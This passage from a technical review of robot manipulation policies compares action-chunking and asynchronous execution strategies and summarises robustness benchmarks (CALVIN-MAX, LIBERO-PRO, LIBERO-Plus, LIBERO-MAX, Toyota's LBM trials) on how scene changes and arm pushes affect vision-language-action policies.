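Li, Han and colleagues compared these strategies on objects that move by themselves. They fine-tuned π0.5 for two simulated benchmarks and three physical tasks:

- picking a red cube out of three from a conveyor belt that was stationary or moved at 2.5 or 5 centimetres a second;
- placing a cylinder in a cup that a person pulled along on a rope;
- grasping a can that a person rolled towards the robot.

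They varied how far ahead the policy predicted, how many actions the robot executed, and whether it paused to compute. They also adapted several published methods to π0.5. The table gives the time from sending an image to receiving the first usable action, measured on a separate task with stationary objects.

| Strategy | What it changes | Time to first action (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing between chunks | Nothing | 0.26–0.30 |
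| FASTER | Computes and sends the nearest actions first | 0.10–0.11 |
| DynamicVLA | Computes continuously and skips actions whose time has passed | 0.25–0.30 |
| Real-time chunking | Fits each chunk to the previous one | 0.32–0.34 |
| ABPolicy | Predicts a smooth curve and refits its start to the latest movements | 0.24 |

In simulation, the best prediction horizon was one second, or 25 steps at 25 commands a second and 30 steps at 30. On the conveyor, with an execution horizon of 10, Li, Han and colleagues found that policies that paused to compute succeeded in 20 per cent of attempts, against 60 to 75 per cent for the asynchronous methods. Shorter execution horizons widened this gap in simulation, because each extra chunk adds a pause during which the object keeps moving.

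A fast first action did not guarantee the best result. ABPolicy did best, and real-time chunking matched FASTER although its first action took three times as long to arrive. Li, Han and colleagues explain that when a new chunk starts far from the old one, the robot has to jump, which hurts more than the faster computation helps.

The best execution horizon also depended on training length. It was 5 actions after 1,000 training steps and 15 after 5,000. The longer-trained policy barely moved during the first actions of each chunk. If the robot replanned after 5 actions, the scene had hardly changed, so the policy predicted the same slow start again. Successful attempts took 15.1 seconds and 61 predictions with a horizon of 5, but 8.6 seconds and 12 predictions with 15.

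Adaptive Action Chunking adjusts the execution horizon to the policy's uncertainty by sampling 20 chunks and stopping execution where they start to disagree most sharply. It never beat the best fixed horizon over 45 attempts per setting, and it increased the time to the first action on the conveyor from 0.14 to 0.29 seconds. The chunks may disagree because several actions are equally good, in which case a new image does not help the policy choose. They may also agree just before the object moves away. *Don't Throw Away the Tail* reports a similar problem on RoboTwin, where the method lowered π0.5's success rate from 59.7 to 53.1 per cent.

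The largest change came from sending commands faster. On the fast belt, raising the rate from 20 to 30 commands a second increased ABPolicy's success rate from 13 to 93 per cent and FASTER's from 0 to 33 per cent, over 15 attempts each. Li, Han and colleagues attribute this to the robot finishing each chunk sooner and so acting on newer observations. But the arm also moves 50 per cent faster, which by itself helps it catch a moving cube. The demonstrations used stationary, slow and medium belts, so the fast belt may have been quicker than any in the training data.

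Changing the policy helped less consistently. Giving it 0.8 seconds of motion history, a narrower change than the long contexts in the furniture study, improved results on the conveyor but worsened them on the rolling can. Reinforcement learning that adjusts the policy's starting noise raised the 1,000-step policy to between 64 and 69 per cent on the conveyor, but the same policy reached 71 per cent without further training when the robot executed 5 actions per chunk.

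Li, Han and colleagues conclude that responsiveness depends as much on how a robot executes its policy as on the policy itself. Frequent replanning helped when the new prediction differed from the old one, arrived while the arm was still moving, and joined the current motion smoothly. Most physical comparisons used 15 to 20 attempts per setting, and people moved the cups and cans by hand, so the ranking of methods with similar scores is uncertain. The experiments show which strategies keep up with a moving object, but not which reduce compounding error, because they did not measure how far the robot drifted from its demonstrations.

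## When the scene changes: robustness tests of chunked and diffusion policies

A robot can end up in situations that its demonstrations don't cover either because the scene changes or because the policy's own mistakes compound. The scene changes when, for example, a conveyor belt moves a cube during the task, someone bumps the camera or switches on a lamp, or a mug stands ten centimetres from its usual place. A single success rate doesn't distinguish failures caused by such changes from failures caused by compounding error.

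### Self-caused and imposed shift

In a self-caused shift, the gripper might drift 5 millimetres to the left of its usual approach to the mug while the camera, lamp and mug stay as they were in training. In an imposed shift, something outside the policy changes. For example, the camera might turn by a few degrees, so that the mug appears in a different part of the image even if the gripper is exactly where the demonstrator held it.

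A method that reduces the shift caused by a policy's own errors may not help when the scene itself changes. The guarantee for action chunking limits execution error to K times the on-expert error, which is the policy's error on the demonstrator's own states, and chunking works by keeping K small. If K is 5 and the on-expert error is 0.1 millimetres, the robot ends up at most 0.5 millimetres off. Turning the camera doesn't change K, but it raises the on-expert error. If the network now misjudges the mug's position by 30 millimetres, the guarantee allows the gripper to miss the mug even when K is 1, and a chunk would move it smoothly to the wrong place. Corrections collected with the old camera view don't help either, because they contain none of the new images.

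A push on the arm comes from outside, but it leaves the robot in a state that the policy's own errors might also have produced, so a policy that recovers well from drift should cope with it.

### The same change, early or late

Pakdamansavoji (2026), in *CALVIN-MAX*, measured what a sudden change costs ten published policies. The tests use the CALVIN simulator, in which a policy carries out five written instructions in a row in a scene that it did not see in training. It has 360 steps for each instruction, and the episode ends at the first failure. Each test case adds one change to one instruction and consists of three runs:

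- In the undisturbed run, nothing changes.
- In the early run, the change is already there when the affected instruction begins.
- In the mid-motion run, the same change arrives while the robot is moving, usually when the gripper first comes within 6 centimetres of the object.

All three runs use the same actions until the affected instruction starts, and the mid-motion run also copies the undisturbed run until the change. Otherwise, a policy might fail after a change only because the arm was already in a worse position when the instruction started. The computer replays the recorded actions from the beginning in a fresh simulator, using the same random draws. In 293 checks with no change, 283 replays matched the original run exactly.

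The drop in performance from the undisturbed run to the early run shows the effect of working in a changed scene, and the gap between the early and mid-motion runs shows the effect of timing. The benchmark has 7,828 cases. Pakdamansavoji formed hypotheses on 672 cases, fixed them, and then tested them on 1,526 held-out cases per policy, which produced the main results.

Five of the eight core changes affect only what the robot sees: a camera shift, image noise, different lighting, recoloured furniture and extra objects on the table. The other three move the target, move its destination, or put an obstacle in the way. The table gives success on the affected instruction across these eight changes.

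| Policy | Diffusion or flow | Actions predicted / executed | Undisturbed (%) | Early change (%) | Mid-motion change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOWER | Yes | 10 / 10 | 92.7 | 84.6 | 88.2 |
| X-VLA | Yes | 30 / 20 | 81.8 | 69.6 | 73.2 |
| MoDE | Yes | 10 / 10 | 79.3 | 71.2 | 73.6 |
| π0.5 | Yes | 5 / 5 | 75.0 | 69.0 | 70.0 |
| 3D Diffuser Actor | Yes | 19 / 19 | 38.2 | 30.6 | 32.1 |
| UniVLA | No | 12 / 12 | 71.5 | 59.8 | 61.7 |
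| Seer-Large | No | 1 / 1 | 85.1 | 77.3 | 79.6 |
| GR-1 | No | 1 / 1 | 66.5 | 53.4 | 56.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | No | 1 / 1 | 57.2 | 45.2 | 47.5 |
| RoboFlamingo | No | 1 / 1 | 51.4 | 44.7 | 47.0 |

When the scene changed mid-motion, the six chunked policies lost between 4.6 and 9.8 points, and the four single-step policies lost between 4.4 and 9.9. The diffusion and flow policies lost between 4.6 and 8.6, so neither chunking nor the use of diffusion or flow stands out as a protection.

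These figures understate the damage because they include cases where the change never took effect, which keep their undisturbed results. This happens, for example, when the robot has already failed an earlier instruction. For 3D Diffuser Actor, the change took effect in only 45 per cent of cases, so its average loss of 6.1 points corresponds to about 14 points in those cases. The policies also differ in training data, size and cameras, and Pakdamansavoji warns that the rows compare released policies rather than designs.

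### Discarding the queue and rewinding the arm

Changes that affected only what the robot saw reduced performance by 5.4 points less when they came mid-motion than when they came at the start of the instruction. For changes to objects, obstacles or the robot itself, timing had no detectable effect (−0.6 points, 95 per cent interval −2.2 to +0.9).

A late visual change may do less harm because the robot still has a chunk of queued actions planned from a clean image, or because it is closer to finishing. Two further runs separate these explanations. One discards the queued actions when the scene changes, so the policy has to predict again from the altered images. The other does the same and then rewinds the arm, along with whatever the policy remembers, to the moment the instruction began, but leaves the altered scene in place.

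Every policy did worse with the robot rewound than with it mid-motion. The table breaks down this gap for the six policies that had a queue to discard.

| Policy | Actions executed per prediction | Lead over rewound run (points) | Due to queued actions | Due to arm position and memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 20 | 6.2 | 4.7 | 1.5 |
| 3D Diffuser Actor | 19 | 20.4 | 5.1 | 15.3 |
| UniVLA | 12 | 9.2 | 2.1 | 7.1 |
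| FLOWER | 10 | 5.7 | 1.5 | 4.1 |
| MoDE | 10 | 3.2 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| π0.5 | 5 | 3.0 | −0.5 | 3.5 |

The two policies that execute the longest chunks gained most from their queues, though only X-VLA's and FLOWER's gains are clearly above zero. The four single-step policies have no queue, yet they beat their rewound runs by 4.0 to 8.1 points, so most of the protection comes from progress already made. Part of 3D Diffuser Actor's large lead over its rewound runs comes from the step limit, because a rewound robot has fewer of its 360 steps left and this policy was designed for a limit of 1,200.

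X-VLA's result recalls Lazzati and colleagues' argument for using older observations, except that here the experimenter, rather than the robot's own drift, degraded the newer observation.

Outdated action chunks cannot explain most of the failures that occurred after the target block was moved. Pakdamansavoji tested one policy, FLOWER, by emptying its queue of planned actions at the exact moment of a physical change. This recovered 2.3 of the 8.5 points lost, with an interval from −2.3 to +7.1, so the gain may be zero. The movements of the robot across the ten policies also suggest that old plans were not the main problem. After the block was moved, the gripper usually turned towards its new position within a few steps, and only 27 of the 150 failed attempts came within 3 centimetres of the old one.

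The scene change also lowered success on the instruction after the affected one. In cases where all three runs completed the affected instruction, success on the next was 85.5 per cent with no change, 78.0 after an early change and 77.5 after a mid-motion one. The changed scene seems to reduce success again at each instruction, whether the change came early or mid-motion. This differs from compounding error, which a policy can in principle avoid by staying close to the demonstrator's path.

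### A push on the arm

CALVIN-MAX also includes the disturbance closest to self-caused shift. In 100 cases per policy, the simulator displaces the arm by 5 or 10 centimetres mid-movement without changing the scene.

Here the chunked policies lost an average of 1.8 points of success, with changes ranging from −6 to +3, while the four single-step policies lost an average of 7.8, with losses ranging from 5 to 11. One would expect this if executing chunks limits the growth of a deviation.

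The evidence is thin, however. Each figure rests on a handful of changed outcomes, and the study was not designed to compare the two groups. Three of the four single-step policies also receive 10 to 12 past frames, so a sudden jump of the arm gives them a history unlike any in the recordings, a problem that policies observing only the present do not have.

### Near-perfect scores on LIBERO

Many results in the preceding sections come from LIBERO, where good policies now succeed in more than 90 per cent of attempts. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain why such a score is weak evidence of how a policy handles imposed shift. A LIBERO test uses the same instruction, objects, background and goal as the training recordings, and only the objects' starting positions differ, by amounts too small to notice. A policy can therefore succeed by repeating a recorded movement, like the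 lookup table that matched a diffusion policy at grasping cups.

When Zhou and colleagues removed the bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the robot still closed its gripper where the bottle normally stands. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the robot made almost the same movement as it had with the original instruction.

Zhou and colleagues then moved the objects. The success rates of OpenVLA, which predicts one action at a time, and π0 fell to zero once the displacement passed 0.2 of the simulator's units, while π0.5 tolerated displacements of up to about 0.4. On one group of tasks with altered positions, π0.5 succeeded in 38 per cent of attempts and the other two never succeeded. Since π0 and π0.5 both generate chunks by flow matching, the difference between them must come from something else, and the researchers point to π0.5's larger architecture and more varied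 training data.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang et al., 2025) perturbs the same tasks in seven ways to build a benchmark of 10,030 variants. The table shows some of its first results. π0-FAST is a version of π0 that outputs its chunk as a sequence of discrete symbols instead of denoising it. OpenVLA-OFT is a version of OpenVLA that predicts chunks by regression.

| What changed | π0 (%) | π0-FAST (%) | OpenVLA-OFT (%) | OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera (%) | OpenVLA (%) |
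|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.2 | 85.5 | 97.1 | 95.3 | 76.5 |
| Camera viewpoint | 15.8 | 66.4 | 59.7 | 16.8 | 1.1 |
| Robot's starting pose | 6.6 | 24.8 | 37.2 | 43.7 | 4.1 |
| Object layout | 70.4 | 70.3 | 77.1 | 72.3 | 31.6 |
| Image noise | 79.4 | 75.8 | 76.7 | 51.4 | 19.3 |
| Lighting | 79.6 | 73.0 | 85.8 | 68.2 | 4.4 |
| Background | 78.5 | 67.7 | 92.4 | 92.5 | 25.3 |
| Wording of the instruction | 61.0 | 63.3 | 81.5 | 73.2 | 26.8 |

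Every policy did much worse with a new camera viewpoint or starting pose. The flow policy, π0, scored far below π0-FAST under both changes, and chunked regression beat π0 under every change except image noise.

The single-step policy, OpenVLA, did worst throughout, but it also had the lowest success rate to begin with and has no wrist-camera input. That input can matter a lot, since removing it from OpenVLA-OFT cut success under a changed viewpoint from 59.7 to 16.8 per cent. Even without the wrist camera, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded from a new starting pose 43.7 per cent of the time, against 4.1 per cent for OpenVLA. Chunking may have helped, since an unfamiliar pose resembles the result of drift. But OpenVLA-OFT also replaced OpenVLA's discrete actions with continuous ones, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of chunking.

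With the instruction left blank, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one group of tasks, so its actions had depended little on the instruction. This explains the good scores under reworded instructions.

More varied training data helped. Fei and colleagues further trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 recordings with altered scenes. Its success rate rose from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent under new camera viewpoints, but only from 21.7 to 30.3 per cent under new starting poses. The policy still predicted chunks by regression, so the gains came from the added recordings.

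Newer policies are more robust, but they have the same weak points. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a policy that scored 96.75 per cent on LIBERO and 80.03 per cent on all of LIBERO-Plus without further training. The method in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) expresses actions relative to what the robot sees instead of in fixed room coordinates. It reached 98.3 per cent under altered lighting, but 69.7 per cent under camera changes and 66.0 per cent under changes to the robot's starting pose.

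*LIBERO-MOR* (2026) grades each change by severity. The success rate of GR00T N1.7, a newer version of the GR00T models described earlier, fell from 63 to 46 to 29 per cent as the camera moved further. It fell from 59.5 to 16.5 per cent as noise in the gripper's pose increased, but stayed at about 61 per cent when the instructions were paraphrased.

### Changing LIBERO in the middle of a task

*LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduced the paired runs that CALVIN-MAX builds on. Fourteen policies each completed 8,000 pairs, with one run in each pair undisturbed and the other with a change just before the grasp. Each policy lost between 11.0 and 25.7 points, and for eleven of them, moving the target caused the largest drop.

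They also varied the execution horizon of four policies on 800 of these pairs. The gap between disturbed and undisturbed runs stayed between 11.1 and 23.0 points at all 18 settings. If long chunks made robots vulnerable to sudden changes, executing fewer actions at a time should have closed that gap.

When the scene changed, X-VLA's success rate was 10.8 per cent if it executed 2 actions per prediction and 39.2 per cent if it executed 16. However, the gap between its success with and without the change also grew. Longer chunks made this policy better at the task in general, and it kept some of that improvement when the scene changed. Looking only at the scores after the change would wrongly suggest that longer chunks made it more robust.

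Cleaning up the camera images before X-VLA received them narrowed the gap without retraining the policy. On 300 cases with sudden image noise, it raised success from 40.7 to 47.7 per cent, while the undisturbed score stayed almost unchanged at 67.0 per cent.

### Toyota's blind trials on physical robots

All these benchmarks are simulated. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, by Toyota Research Institute's LBM team (2025), reports the most careful test on physical robots. A large behavior model (LBM) is a policy trained on many tasks at once. The team trained theirs on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations and asked whether this pretraining makes a policy better than one trained from scratch on a single task. Every policy was a diffusion policy that ran at ten steps a second, predicted 16 actions and executed 8.

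The study includes 1,800 physical trials, with 50 for each combination of task, policy and condition. The operator did not know which policy was in control. From each starting arrangement, the policies each made one attempt, in random order, so that a change in daylight, for example, would not favour one of them. Between attempts, the operator restored the arrangement by matching the live camera picture to a stored image. A second group rechecked about 27 per cent of the trials and disagreed with the recorded success or failure in 2.3 per cent of those.

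The team calculated a 95 per cent range for each true success rate, starting from the assumption that all rates were equally likely. The range is about 37 to 63 per cent for 25 successes in 50 trials, and about 30 to 70 per cent for 10 successes in 20 trials, the number used in many robot experiments. These ranges describe a single trained network and do not include the variation that could come from training it again.

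Success rates fell on most tasks when the team changed the conditions, but pretraining reduced the drop. In simulation, with about 200 attempts per setting, the fine-tuned pretrained policy was clearly better than the single-task policy on 3 of 16 tasks under ordinary conditions and on 10 of 16 under shifted ones. On physical robots it was clearly better in 2 of 3 comparisons under ordinary conditions and 2 of 5 under shifted ones. Pooled over tasks, it did better under both. Without fine-tuning, the pretrained policy did no better than the single-task policy overall, and on physical robots it was sometimes worse.

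On a simulated task of turning a cup upside down, the pretrained and further trained policy succeeded in only 33.5 per cent of attempts under ordinary conditions. In 89 of 200 attempts the robot never left its starting pose, a failure similar to the pauses discussed earlier. It did not get stuck in this way under shifted conditions, so changing the scene can evidently prevent some failures as well as cause others.

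This study supports the view that varied data protects against imposed shift, which the retraining experiment on LIBERO-Plus also suggests. Its results cannot show whether diffusion or chunking contributed to the robustness, because none of its policies used regression or single-step execution.

### Which comparisons exist

To show that diffusion makes a policy more robust, researchers would have to train the same network with and without it, on the same recordings, and test both under the same change. The box-closing experiment in *Action-to-Action Flow Matching* did this, and flow did better, but the experiment covered only one simulated task. Pan and colleagues matched their networks but compared success rates in ordinary test scenes. Chi and colleagues disturbed only Diffusion Policy in their Push-T trials.

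Chunked execution is easier to test, because the same network can run with different execution horizons. *LIBERO-MAX* varied the execution horizon for two of its four policies, π0.5 and Fast-WAM, while keeping the prediction horizon fixed. π0.5 did better with 8 actions than with 2, and Fast-WAM did best with 8 after a change. Neither was tested executing one action at a time, which beat chunked execution in the noisy Push-T test by Liu and colleagues. The two results do not conflict, because random jolts at every step require constant correction, whereas a single camera shift leaves the policy with bad images however often it gets new ones.

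A full test of imposed scene changes would train one network by regression and by flow matching on the same recordings, run each with single actions and with chunks, and put all four versions through the three runs of CALVIN-MAX. The arm push would be the most informative case, because chunks should help there if they limit compounding error. The test would need many cases, since CALVIN-MAX, with 1,526 cases per policy, had only about a one in four chance of detecting a 5-point difference between visual and physical changes in a single policy. It would also need several training runs per version, since three training runs of MoDE differed from one another by about 4 points.
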